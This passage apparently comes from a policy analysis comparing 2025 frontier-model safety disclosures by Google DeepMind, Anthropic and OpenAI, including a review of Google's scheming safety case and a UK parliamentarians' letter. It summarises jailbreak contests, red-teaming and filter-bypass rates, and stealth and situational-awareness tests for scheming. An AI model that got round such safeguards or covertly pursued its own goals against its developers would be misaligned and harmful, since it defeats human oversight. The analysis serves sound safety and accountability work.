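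Google recommends level 2 security on the grounds that low-resourced actors are unlikely to steal a model, which doesn't cover better-resourced thieves. Google describes its recommended levels as minimums and writes that its actual security may often exceed them, so Deep Think's weights may have been better protected than the card suggests. But Stein-Perlman pointed out that Google did not claim to be secure against skilled criminal groups.

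He did not think Deep Think was likely to lead to a catastrophe. He considered misuse by ordinary users a relatively small problem, partly because companies largely know how to prevent it, and he thought almost all the risk would come from more powerful future models. He worried that companies that could not show they protected well against the easier dangers would do worse against harder ones, such as theft by governments or models that pursue their own goals. On theft, he noted that Google's planning went no higher than RAND's level 4 and that only Anthropic said it wanted to protect its models against governments. He judged Google's plan for models with their own goals good in the abstract but not credible without more detail, especially since the company had shared so little about its security and misuse safeguards.

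### What outsiders could do with a published safety case

Google has published a safety case on another risk, scheming, and outsiders have reviewed it. A model schemes when it covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Google's researchers argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm this way because it would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation, and tests suggested it lacked the necessary abilities.

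Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, spent about four person-months examining that argument. They found that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on the tasks Google had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. They also doubted that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone needing to hide anything. They noted that Google had not defined "severe harm" or described the system and setting that the safety case covered.

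The reviewers could not establish whether the safety case played any part in the decision to release Gemini 2.5. Google cited it in the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, which suggests that it might have. But Google's later framework described its approach to this type of risk as exploratory, and the reviewers thought the safety case might have been only research. Google clarified the main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on the draft, but this did not settle the question.

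Readers know that a CBRN safety case was part of Deep Think's launch process, but they can't read it. The review of the scheming case shows that people outside the company can find important gaps in a safety case, some on a first reading. It doesn't show that the CBRN case has similar faults, since that case covers a different danger and relies on safeguards instead of the model's lack of ability. Barrett and colleagues praised Google for publishing the scheming case and said that its shortcomings reflected the state of the field.

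They also accept that developers may have to keep some evidence secret. When that happens, they recommend that the developer say the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, let trusted reviewers see it under controlled conditions. In the Deep Think card, Google said that such evidence existed and explained a little of its role.

### Which omissions protect against misuse

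Google said it withheld the details of its threat models to prevent misuse, but it did not give that reason for the card's other omissions. Security is also a good reason for some of those, but not all.

| Information withheld | Would it help an attacker? | What readers would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Attack routes and bottleneck steps | Yes, a great deal | Whether the protections have gaps |
| What makes a filter or reviewer react | Yes, by showing how to word a request | How well Google separates harmful from harmless use |
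| Exact response times | Somewhat, by showing how long an account stays useful | Whether Google can act before an attacker finishes |
| General type of intervention | Very little | What kind of protection exists |
| Products covered | Only if some product lacks protection | Whether there is an easier way in |
| Total red-teaming effort and success rate | Little, if Google has fixed the weaknesses found | How hard the protections are to defeat |
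| Share of harmless requests blocked | Hardly at all | What the protections cost scientists and students |
| The RSC's view of the remaining risk | Hardly at all | Why Google thought the release acceptable |

The best argument for broader secrecy is that the attackers in question have few resources. An expert might work out how a filter operates without help, but even general information could save time for an amateur who might not. Secrecy also doesn't weaken Google's defences, whereas a published detail might help attackers in a way that nobody foresaw.

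This argument is strong for the first two rows of the table and weak for the last few. Knowing that testers spent a certain number of hours on the protections and found no universal jailbreak wouldn't help an attacker much, and might discourage them. A safety case also shouldn't depend on attackers knowing nothing about the protections. Clymer and colleagues give their red team at least as much information about the safeguards as an attacker would have, so that the test doesn't overstate how well the safeguards work.

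A company can have a legitimate security reason for withholding a bad figure. If testers had broken the protections in an afternoon, publishing this before Google had fixed the problem would invite others to try. The same applies to revealing that a product had no protection or that the response time was several weeks. A good figure would usually be safe to publish, but companies withhold those too, out of habit, commercial caution or fear of having to publish the next one, so readers can't infer from Google's silence that its figures were bad.

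Greenblatt proposed confidential outside review for capability tests. Using it for protections as well would avoid most of this difficulty, because reviewers could publish an opinion on the safety case without revealing anything an attacker could use.

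## May to August 2025: Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents compared with Google's

With Deep Think, Google became the third company in three months to release a model without knowing whether it could significantly help people make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had done so in May with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI in July with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI did so again in August with GPT-5. Each time, the company added protections instead of waiting to find out. The cases are similar enough that Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents are a good guide to what Google could have published about Deep Think.

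### What each company admitted

Anthropic's policy requires AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections against misuse and theft for a model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or use CBRN weapons. OpenAI classes a model as "High" in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. Both thresholds are close to Google's CBRN Uplift Level 1, but Anthropic is clearer than Google about who the user is. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic education, whereas Google never defined its term for the user, "low-resourced".

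Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which covers Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, says the company had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold but could not "clearly rule out" the risk. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) adds that determining a model's status takes longer as the model nears the threshold, and that the company might drop the protections if Opus 4 turned out not to need them.

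OpenAI's position in July was almost the same. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) said the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice in this way. OpenAI classed the model as High anyway, because its earlier models had been close to the threshold and several small improvements could together push a model over it. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT agent was the first product OpenAI had rated High, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* called the classification a "significant step".

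In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI (2025) made a weaker claim, describing the model as still "on the cusp" and saying it was applying the High rating mainly to prepare the organisation for later updates. SecureBio, which tested GPT-5 for OpenAI, found it broadly similar in biology to o3, an April model that OpenAI had not classed as High. A new rating may therefore mean only that a company has become more cautious about the same results, not that the model has a new ability.

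Anthropic explained in its announcement that its policy requires the stronger protections unless the company has established that a model is far enough below the threshold. Google's framework doesn't require equivalent protections for a model at the alert threshold, so Google adopted its own voluntarily.

### The documents side by side

Anthropic spread its account over three documents. The third, the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), is a redacted version of the internal report in which the company argued that its protections were good enough. OpenAI's cards are web pages without page numbers, and the current GPT-5 page includes a section that OpenAI added in April 2026.

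| Document | Date and length | Capability tests and figures | Decision and wording | Protections described | Test results for protections | Outside testers named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4 system card | May, at launch; about 123 pages, 16 on CBRN | Ten biology tests, most with scores and thresholds | ASL-3 as a precaution; "cannot clearly rule out ASL-3 risks" | Brief; details in the next two documents | Refusal rates with and without ASL-3 protections | Deloitte, SecureBio, Signature Science, Faculty.ai, US nuclear security agency |
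| Anthropic: report on activating ASL-3 | May, at launch; about 25 pages, 6 on CBRN misuse and 9 on theft | No new tests | As above | Live filters, monitoring, bug bounty, over 100 security controls | No figures | Deloitte and SecureBio, as advisers |
| Anthropic: safeguards report | May, at launch; 25 pages, all on CBRN | One trial with 24 people | Protections meet the ASL-3 standard | The measures against misuse, in more detail | Blocking rates, red-teaming hours, response times | Deloitte and SecureBio, as advisers |
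| OpenAI: ChatGPT agent system card | 17 July, day of release; web page, roughly half on biology | Seven groups of biology tests, many scores only in charts | High as a precaution; no "definitive evidence" | Refusal training, live monitors, bans, bug bounty | Monitors' error rates, attacks found, novice quiz | SecureBio, Signature Science, FAR.AI, UK and US government institutes |
| OpenAI: GPT-5 system card | August, at launch; web page | Five internal biology tests, plus SecureBio's with a table of scores | High for readiness; "on the cusp" | A separate section on biological and chemical safeguards | Includes refusal of every prompt in SecureBio's agent and long-form tests | SecureBio, Microsoft AI Red Team |
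| Google DeepMind: Deep Think model card | 1 August, day of release; 20 pages, about 5 on CBRN | Multiple-choice scores in a chart; open-ended questions and a survey of 15 experts without figures | Alert threshold reached, CCL undecided; "Further study is required" | Model and system interventions, monitoring, bans, weight security | None for the CBRN protections | None |

By August, Google was publishing its model cards as promptly as its rivals. It released Deep Think and its card on the same day, just as OpenAI's July card has the same date as *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025). The delay that critics had complained about in the spring was gone, but the companies' documents still differed in content.

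xAI released Grok 4 in July but, according to Stein-Perlman, announced only in August that the model had dangerous capabilities and needed safeguards. Meta's Llama 4 card from April had been about as short as Google's. Stein-Perlman listed four companies that had admitted that their models might have dangerous biology capabilities, and Meta was not among them.

### Measured uplift and estimated uplift

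Anthropic tested Opus 4 in a controlled trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people, hired through the contractors SepalAI and Mercor, had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric covering the key steps.

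The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic calculated that Sonnet 4 multiplied the score by 1.70 and Opus 4 by 2.53. In its threat analysis, it had put the acceptable limit at 2.8 and the start of significant additional risk at 5. Opus 4 was below the limit, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out the need for ASL-3.

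Because Anthropic published the numbers, readers can see how uncertain they are. The averages for the control group and the Opus 4 group each have a range of ±13 percentage points. If one true average were at the top of its range and the other at the bottom, the multiplier could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. Both extremes are unlikely, but the trial couldn't distinguish a multiplier of 2.5 from one of 2.8.

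No model could have reached the upper limit, a factor of 5, because the control group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have raised the score only fourfold. Anthropic gives an alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but doesn't define it. If it means the difference between the two scores, no model could have reached that either, since the largest possible difference was 0.75.

The multiplier also depends on who marks the plans and how. The card gives the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, a multiplier of 1.53 on an updated version of Deloitte's rubric. In the spring, Woodside had quoted 2.1 for Anthropic's biology tests. If both figures come from the same trial, as seems likely, the change of rubric removed about half of the measured gain. Every participant in the new trial, with or without Claude, made critical errors, so even a plan that scored 63% would presumably not have worked.

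The trial was also limited by being a written exercise. Anthropic calls such exercises "substantially weaker proxies" for real attacks, which also take hands-on skill, materials and persistence. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) started from the Opus 4 decision and asked whether such tests measure the actual danger.

Google asked its fifteen experts about an attacker's chance of success. This was a more relevant question than the quality of a written plan, because it is closer to what a critical capability level describes. But Google published only the words "substantial uplift in some parts of the harm journey", which readers can't test as they can Anthropic's figures.

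The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a July survey of seven developers, credited only Anthropic with a trial of this kind.

Anthropic described its expert red teaming no more precisely than Google did. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists spent three days questioning the models and noted "substantially increased risk in certain parts" of the route to a weapon, wording similar to the Deep Think card's. OpenAI was only slightly more specific. It had seven experts spend three to five hours each with ChatGPT agent and published their average rating of the model's success on the tasks they tried, about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. The rating doesn't measure how much the model would help someone. The experts thought graduate students with laboratory experience would gain most, and warned that the model still made mistakes that could delay a semi-experienced person by months.

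The three companies got much the same from their experts, and Google consulted more experts than OpenAI did for this exercise. Anthropic had the advantage of a second kind of evidence besides the experts' opinions.

### Thresholds that readers can check

For most of its biology tests, Anthropic also published the result that would raise concern. On two long virology tasks, a score below 50% would count towards ruling out the need for ASL-3, and a score above 80% would count towards requiring it. Opus 4, allowed five attempts, scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. On a set of 33 questions about biological weapons, it beat the experts on 17, and the threshold was 27. It reached human level on three of four sets of laboratory questions, and the threshold required all four.

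These results are mixed, and Anthropic had to weigh them by judgement. Anthropic doesn't explain why a score of 83% wasn't decisive when its upper threshold was 80%, and it is fair to criticise it for that. Nobody could make the same criticism of Google, because Google never disclosed a CBRN threshold for any of its tests.

Unlike Google, Anthropic and OpenAI also said whether their testers used a model that would refuse to help. Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4, including some with the safety training removed, and gave its decision-makers the scores from all of them. OpenAI used a "helpful-only" version of its model, trained not to refuse.

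The results in the GPT-5 card suggest that the effect of refusals depends on the test. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the ordinary version of GPT-5 scored 41.4% and the helpful-only version 37.7%, so removing refusals did not raise the score. In SecureBio's longer tests, some of which had the model work as an agent, the ordinary version refused every prompt, while the helpful-only version did about as well as o3. If Gemini behaved similarly, Google's omission would matter little for its multiple-choice results but might matter greatly for the open-ended questions, on which Google mostly based its verdicts.

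OpenAI applied its High rating to GPT-5 with or without parallel thinking, because running several lines of thought at once can raise scores. It also ran its biology tests on the parallel version. Google gave Deep Think a separate verdict and left Gemini 2.5 Pro below the alert threshold. Google's approach may be correct, because Deep Think also had new training, but OpenAI's makes it harder for users to get around a verdict by running the weaker model many times.

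### Evidence that the protections work

Like Google, Anthropic and OpenAI relied on the assumption that an attacker would need the model's help repeatedly. Anthropic expected dozens of queries over weeks or months, and OpenAI assumed persistent use over the same period. Anthropic acknowledged that someone might instead get a good plan in one short session and carry it out without the model, and said that its assurance was weaker in that case.

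What Anthropic and OpenAI did next, and Google did not, was to publish figures on how hard it is to keep getting answers.

Anthropic's main defence is a pair of filters, language models that read the user's messages and Claude's answers in real time and block dangerous ones. In an automated test, the company applied known evasion tricks to 25 harmful biology questions to produce about 10,000 examples, and the filters blocked 99.7% of them. In a public contest against an earlier version, 339 people got past the filters on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got past them on all eight. Those four took an estimated 50 hours on average, and none took less than 33.

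The second result, the 50 hours, gives limited reassurance about the filters Anthropic deployed, partly for reasons that Anthropic itself lists. The deployed filters were smaller than those in the contest and tuned to raise fewer false alarms, so they could be easier to beat. They also covered only biological weapons at first, whereas the contest was about chemical weapons.

Anthropic also tested how quickly it could repair a weakness. It trained a filter on variations of attacks it had already seen, which cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to about 0.5%. Building the new filter took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though deploying it could take days. The new filter also wrongly blocked more harmless material, with false alarms on one set of advanced biology questions rising from 17.9% to 21.5%. Google's equivalent statement was that it could deploy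 updates "rapidly".

Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. An attacker with months to spare could wait for such a day. Anthropic argued that jailbreaks usually make a model's answers worse, and it ran a trial to check. Twenty-four people with scientific backgrounds but no biology experience, in three groups of eight, wrote plans for acquiring a virus. The group with the protected model and a working jailbreak did no better than the group with only internet search, despite having an extra day. The group with an unprotected model did significantly better than both. Groups of eight are too small to rule out a moderate benefit from the jailbreak, and Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would do as badly.

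OpenAI checked ChatGPT agent's conversations in two stages. A fast classifier identified content about biology, catching 96% of it in tests, and a slower reasoning model then classified that content as dangerous or harmless. On deliberately difficult examples, the second model caught 84% of the dangerous content, and about 35% of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT agent itself to respond safely, which it did for 88% of the most challenging prompts from expert red teamers.

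These figures let readers roughly estimate how often the whole system would fail and see which assumptions the estimate depends on. If the layers failed independently and the rates carried over from one set of test prompts to another, a little over 2% of the hardest requests would get a dangerous answer. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. For example, a disguised request that gets past one layer may well get past the next.

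OpenAI also reported the weaknesses that outside testers had found. The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing, with help from internal information that ordinary users wouldn't have. OpenAI wrote that it had patched all seven and would give the institute the updated system to test, so the card doesn't include independent confirmation that the patches worked. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, spent 40 hours testing and found three partial weaknesses. Sixteen red teamers with relevant doctorates made 179 submissions, each with one or more conversations attached, and 16 submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI fixed those or decided on review that the content was acceptable.

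Google argues that monitoring will catch persistent attackers. OpenAI tested its own monitoring on a small scale by sending two days of red-teaming traffic through its normal enforcement process. Every active red teamer ended up in the queue for high-risk human review, and staff banned the accounts. The red teamers were attacking as hard as they could, and a patient attacker would be harder to spot. Still, OpenAI at least ran such a test, and reported it in only a few sentences.

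OpenAI also tested novices on the protected product. People with scientific training outside biology took two one-hour quizzes about producing dangerous biological agents, one with ordinary search tools and one with ChatGPT agent as well. On the first topic, average scores were 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it, and on the second they were 37.8% and 36.9%. OpenAI had designed the study to detect only a large effect and found none, so a moderate one remains possible. The results also can't show whether the model lacked the knowledge or the protections kept it from the user. This hardly matters for judging the released product, but it means the quiz can't replace a test like Anthropic's, which used an unprotected model.

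Stein-Perlman seems right that OpenAI and "especially Anthropic" had given decent evidence that their protections were fairly robust, though neither had published a complete and valid safety case.

### Where Google published as much, or more

The Deep Think card is much more precise outside CBRN. Google DeepMind reported that the model solved 73 of 76 easy hacking challenges, all 13 medium ones and 3 of 13 hard ones. On a second set, which tests the skills needed for real cyberattacks, it solved 6 of 8 easy, 17 of 28 medium and 4 of 12 hard challenges. Google also gave the number of attempts behind these results. OpenAI's July card presents most of its hacking scores as charts, so Google's card is at least as easy to check in this area.

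To test machine learning research skills, Google used five of the seven tasks in a public benchmark, leaving out the other two because they required internet access. It gave the model's average score, 0.96 on a scale set by human-written solutions, and charted the results for each task with error bars. Anthropic reported more in this area, with about a dozen pages on software and research tasks.

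Google also tested for deceptive alignment. Deep Think solved 3 of 11 challenges on understanding its own situation and 1 of 4 on acting without being noticed, not counting one that Google assumed it could solve because earlier models had. OpenAI's July card has no comparable test, and *ChatGPT Agent*, a blog post about the card from the same month, points out that OpenAI said nothing about misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic's alignment assessment took up 30 pages, far more than Google's.

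Google's internal CBRN tests were broader than Anthropic's and OpenAI's in that their open-ended questions covered radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biology. Anthropic ran no internal tests on chemical, radiological or nuclear risks. It relied on government partners for these, and it publishes none of the nuclear and radiological results from its work with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. OpenAI's category covers only biological and chemical risks, and OpenAI mostly tests for the biological ones.

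Google made a clearer claim about the security of its model weights than OpenAI did, because it named a RAND level. OpenAI described its controls in general terms, and the *ChatGPT Agent* post criticizes the company for not stating whether it had the security its own rules require for a High model. Anthropic gave the most detail, including more than 100 new controls and the share of its staff working on security (5.2%). But its standard doesn't cover insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that handle the weights. Stein-Perlman considered this exclusion dubious because outsiders can often hack an insider's account, and noted that Anthropic added the exclusion just before it had to meet the standard.

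Anthropic and OpenAI also withheld a lot of other information. Like Google, Anthropic kept the details of its threat models private. It also withheld some of its CBRN thresholds and results, but gave its outside testing partners the full assessment. OpenAI published a summary of its internal safeguards report and left out anything that might help an attacker. All three companies therefore agreed that the steps of an attack should stay private, but they differed on whether to publish total scores, error rates and testers' names.

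### Length and information

Anthropic's system card is six times as long as the Deep Think card, but length is a poor measure of how much more information it contains about weapons. Twenty-two of its pages concern the model's welfare, which is more than the length of Google's entire card. Anthropic's report on activating ASL-3 runs to about 25 pages and describes the company's intentions in detail, but it includes very few results and no figures on how often the filters work.

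A short document can also be enough if a longer one supplies the details. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, an August addendum for an updated Opus 4, has about 22 pages, roughly three of them on CBRN. It is about the size of Google's card, but its readers can consult the May documents for the trial and the filter tests. Google similarly referred readers of the Deep Think card to the Gemini 2.5 technical report, but that report contains no comparable CBRN figures.

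In the summary table of the Deep Think card, Google gives six fractions in the cybersecurity row. In the CBRN row directly above, it writes that the model "provides uplift in some stages of some harm journeys". Both entries take up a few lines, which is the clearest evidence that Google did not leave out CBRN figures for lack of space.

CBRN information is more dangerous to publish than a count of hacking puzzles. That justifies some of the difference, but it can't easily justify all of it, because Anthropic and OpenAI faced the same danger and still published totals. Google could have given the average of its experts' estimates, the main results from testing its protections and the names of its outside testers in half a page.

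Google might have had a specific reason to withhold any one of these details. For instance, its experts studied only a few scenarios, so an average could hint at which ones worried them. Some outside testers may also have asked not to be named. Google gave no such reasons in the card.

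## August 2025: lawmakers accuse Google of breaking its promises

On 29 August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust" over Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had signed *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter to the company's chief executive organised by the British branch of the campaign group PauseAI. The letter is about the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and whether Google had kept the Frontier AI Safety Commitments it made in Seoul in 2024. It doesn't mention Deep Think, which Google had released four weeks earlier without knowing whether the model had reached the CBRN level. In response to the letter, Google disclosed for the first time who some of its outside testers were and that the UK AI Security Institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release.

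### From a protest to a letter

PauseAI ultimately wants a moratorium on developing frontier AI until people can ensure that advanced systems will be safe, but it asked Google for much less. It protested outside Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June. *The Google DeepMind Protest* (PauseAI, 2025) contained the three requests that the parliamentarians later signed.

The British government had also avoided giving a verdict. On 2 July a parliamentarian asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology for its assessment of Google's compliance over Gemini 2.5 Pro. The minister Feryal Clark replied on 7 July that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that the AI Security Institute, which is part of the department, was in discussions with all the major developers. The department had given the same answer a few days earlier when asked whether it would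 hold talks with Google on the subject. Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) records both answers.

Clark also welcomed Google's "plans to publish safety cases". Even so, in August Google kept its safety case for Deep Think private.

PauseAI's volunteers then emailed their MPs and asked them to sign the letter. The signatories came from more than ten parties. Besides members of the House of Commons, they included peers, bishops and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Among them were Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and Baroness Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights. (The letter's web page now lists 63.)

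The signatories complained that no safety report had accompanied the release, that the model card said nothing substantive about outside testing, and that Google had refused to tell journalists whether government agencies had taken part. Calling a model "experimental", they wrote, does not release a company from its obligations when anyone on the internet can use it. They asked Google to:

- define "deployment" so that it covers any model the public can use;
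- publish a specific timetable for safety reports on all future models;
- state for each release which government agencies and independent groups tested the model, and exactly when.

Granting the three requests would not have made Google's CBRN verdict easier to check, because Google could still have published a report with no thresholds, grades or estimates of uplift. But granting the third would have settled whether anyone outside the company had examined the model before the public could use it, which outsiders had been unable to establish since April.

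The signatories were too harsh in two places. They wrote that "only a minimal" model card had appeared after a month. The minimal card came after 22 days, and by the end of the month Google had replaced it with a 17-page edition that included CBRN results but still had very little about outside testers. The signatories also left out the June technical report, which has several pages on outside testing.

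They also wrote that Google would be "among the first to abandon" the Seoul standards. The clearest promise made in Seoul was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, and Google kept it. By then there were twenty signatories, and eight had not kept it, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

### What Google told TIME

Google denied the accusation. "We're fulfilling our public commitments," a spokesperson told TIME, which had received the letter before publication. The spokesperson said that Google's models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including checks by the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Nolan reported that Google sent Fortune much the same statement.

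Google had ignored an earlier press question about whether it had given Gemini 2.5 Pro to governments. It now told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK institute and a "diverse group of external experts", including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But the institute had received the model only after the 25 March release.

The institute had not yet seen Gemini 2.5 Pro when the public first used it. Someone who read only Google's statement would probably have assumed that it had, because Google described the institute's checks as part of its "development process". That description may be literally true, since Google continued to revise the model until June. TIME did not report how much later the institute received the model, which version it tested or what it found. The article also doesn't mention the institute's American counterpart, which Fortune had asked about in April.

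A reader interested in weapons could learn little from the three names. Apollo Research is known for testing whether models deceive their developers, and the technical report describes outside tests of that kind. Dreadnode works on hacking and AI. TIME did not report which risks each group had examined, and Google's list was incomplete, so readers still could not tell who had played the attackers in the chemical and biological exercise, or who had tested the model on radiological and nuclear weapons.

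All the outside testing that *Gemini 2.5* describes used the version of the model released on 6 May, six weeks after the public first got access to the model. The testing groups may have received that version somewhat earlier.

### Commitment I: a late report or a late assessment?

Under commitment I, companies assess the risks of a model before deploying it. PauseAI accused Google of violating "the spirit" of this commitment by publishing its first safety report almost a month after release and omitting outside testing from it. Both complaints are about publication, but commitment I is about assessment. Google would have kept it by finishing every test on 24 March, even if it had published nothing until April.

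A complaint about late publication fits better under commitment VII, on public transparency, but that one sets no date.

The charge that Google assessed the risks too late remains unproven. TIME reported that Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini models, had said in early April that the company had already run safety tests. She did not specify CBRN tests, nor did Google in its other statements that spring, and Google has never published the dates of its CBRN tests. Google could also repeat its argument from May about the tests of Gemini 2.0.

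The disclosure about the UK institute relates to a different part of commitment I, under which companies "should also consider" outside evaluations "as appropriate", including those by home governments. In a comment on the May 2024 post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a reader called this wording "quite soft" and hoped for something much stronger at the following year's summit.

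It is also unclear whether the wording covers the UK institute. The text in AGORA defines an organisation's home government as the government of the country where it has its headquarters. For Google that is the United States, but Google DeepMind is based in London.

Still, Google can't easily argue that outside testing wasn't appropriate for this model. Its own rule, stated in *Gemini 2.5*, is to bring in independent groups when a model has new capabilities or performs significantly better. Google reported "marked improvements across the board" for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it did bring in such groups. The remaining dispute is whether it had to do so before the release.

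That depends on what "deploying" means, which the Seoul text doesn't define. If Google deployed the model when it became generally available on 17 June, the outside tests came first. If it deployed the model on 25 March, the institute was involved too late to influence the decision. The March date seems much more appropriate for CBRN risk, because a person looking for help with a weapon could use an experimental model as easily as a finished one, and Google could not take back an answer once the user had it.

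On that reading, Google went against the purpose of commitment I, though the words "should" and "as appropriate" make it hard to show that Google violated its exact wording.

### Commitment VIII: does "third party external testers" explain anything?

PauseAI had a better case on commitment VIII, which requires companies to say what part, if any, outsiders play in their risk assessments. PauseAI accused Google of "explicitly" violating this commitment by not stating whether governments took part, even after reporters asked.

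The first card did not mention outsiders. In the 28 April edition, Google mentioned "third party external testers" but gave no details about them. Readers therefore can't tell how the testers took part, which is what the commitment is about, or whether any of them worked for a government.

Google did much better in its June technical report, which describes what access the groups had, whether Google paid them, who chose the methods and what the groups found. PauseAI objected that the later reports still did not name the testers. But the commitment lists kinds of outsiders and doesn't require Google to name them.

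PauseAI's claim about governments is harder to assess. It wrote that Google hadn't stated in any of its reports up to June whether governments were involved. The edition of *Gemini 2.5* in circulation in December 2025 mentions "a government body" among the outside groups that Google engages for its most improved models. If that phrase was already there in June, PauseAI overlooked it, but readers wouldn't have learned much from it. Google was describing its general practice and didn't name the body or the models that body had tested. In the section on outside tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google listed only "civil society and commercial organizations".

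Google had explained the role of government by 29 August, but it did so to a magazine, five months after the release and after 60 parliamentarians had complained. Its best defence is that it did answer and that commitment VIII has no deadline, but this was a poor way to keep a promise of transparency. Google could easily have answered Fortune in April, when even "no" or "not yet" would have been enough.

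So Google did not meet commitment VIII in April, and it did not meet the part about governments until August. PauseAI did not pursue the rest of the commitment, which covers the role of outsiders in judging whether a company's safety framework is adequate and whether the company follows it. That part may matter more for the CBRN verdict, because Google alone decided what its own tests and those of the outside groups meant for the critical level.

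### When is a report due?

Some regular critics of Google's safety reports had doubts about the letter. Stein-Perlman, who two days earlier had called Google's account of its safeguards almost empty, wrote on the forum LessWrong that he did not "feel good about this critique". He doubted that Google had broken any commitment. The press had reported a pledge to "publicly report" on models, but neither that pledge nor the similar one to the White House requires a company to publish at the time of release. But he thought Google might have broken commitment I, depending on what counts as assessing risks and on facts he did not remember.

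He was right about the pledge. TIME and Fortune both described it as covering risk assessments, but in the Seoul text it appears in the preamble, applies to a model's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, and gives no date.

Stein-Perlman also objected that other companies were doing far worse. He ranked Google no lower than third for publishing test results, well ahead of Meta and xAI. He also considered public release a bad moment to focus on, partly because he thinks most of the risk comes from companies using their models internally.

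A defender of the letter sent him PauseAI's list of violations and argued that the letter understated the problem. The defender thought the main news was that the UK institute had not had the model before release, which defeated much of the institute's purpose. The defender also reasoned that if Google had not given the institute early access, it had probably not given it to anyone else. This is only an inference, but the technical report supports it, since the tests the report describes used the May version.

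Stein-Perlman then apologised for criticising without reading everything. He conceded that "on balance" Google had not fully complied with the Seoul commitments for Gemini 2.5, and added that perhaps he didn't care much about these commitments. But he did not say which commitment he had in mind or withdraw his point about dates.

On that point, one commenter argued that people who hear a company promise to report on its models will expect the report when the model comes out, because a late one is of little use. In this commenter's view, a company that knows this and stays silent shouldn't later rely on the literal wording. Another agreed that if Google had wanted more time, it should have said so, for instance by promising to publish within two months of release, or to test its most powerful model every four months instead of testing each model once.

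One participant preferred a deadline a month after release, arguing that a release-day deadline would lead companies to rush their tests and force their safety staff to set the wrong priorities. The defender of the letter replied that the delay mattered mainly because it suggested that Google had not tested the model thoroughly before release and had used no outside testers.

I think both sides have a point here, but they are talking about different documents.

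A full report takes weeks to write, and a good one may be worth waiting for. The argument about rushing therefore explains why the report was late, but not why Google gave no result at all for about a month. If Google had finished its CBRN tests by 25 March, it could have announced in one line that day that the model had not reached the critical level, and published the evidence in April. If the tests needed more time, Google could have postponed the release.

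As in April, the delay is weak evidence about Google's internal tests, because companies publish late for many reasons, including legal review and disorganisation. The evidence about outside testing is more direct, because Google confirmed that the UK institute joined late.

### Promises and norms

Much of the anger at Google came from comparing it with its rivals, and critics expected some things that were not in any document Google had signed.

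| Expectation | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | Seoul commitment I | Promise, but "deployment" is undefined |
| Consider outside evaluations | Seoul commitment I | Promise, but only "as appropriate" |
| Explain whether and how governments and others take part | Seoul commitment VIII | Promise, with no exception and no date |
| Report on every significant new model | White House commitments | Promise, with no date |
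| Publish the report on release day | Rivals' usual practice | Norm |
| Give outside testers the model before release | Rivals' practice | Norm, arguably implied by commitment I |
| Name the testers | Rivals' practice | Norm |

Google's rivals did not always follow these norms either. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, according to TIME. Google took the same amount of time to publish its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. xAI released Grok 4 in July without a safety report.

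Early access for outsiders was common but often brief. The blogger miclchen collected the published figures in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* with the help of an AI model and checked only some of them, so they should be treated with some caution. METR, an organisation that tests what models can do on their own, had about a week with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and seven days with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. It received GPT-5 four weeks before release. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations of the gravest risks. The code dates from July 2025, too late to apply to the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A week is too short for much of the work that CBRN testing requires, but a week's access before release would have given the UK institute a chance to raise an alarm.

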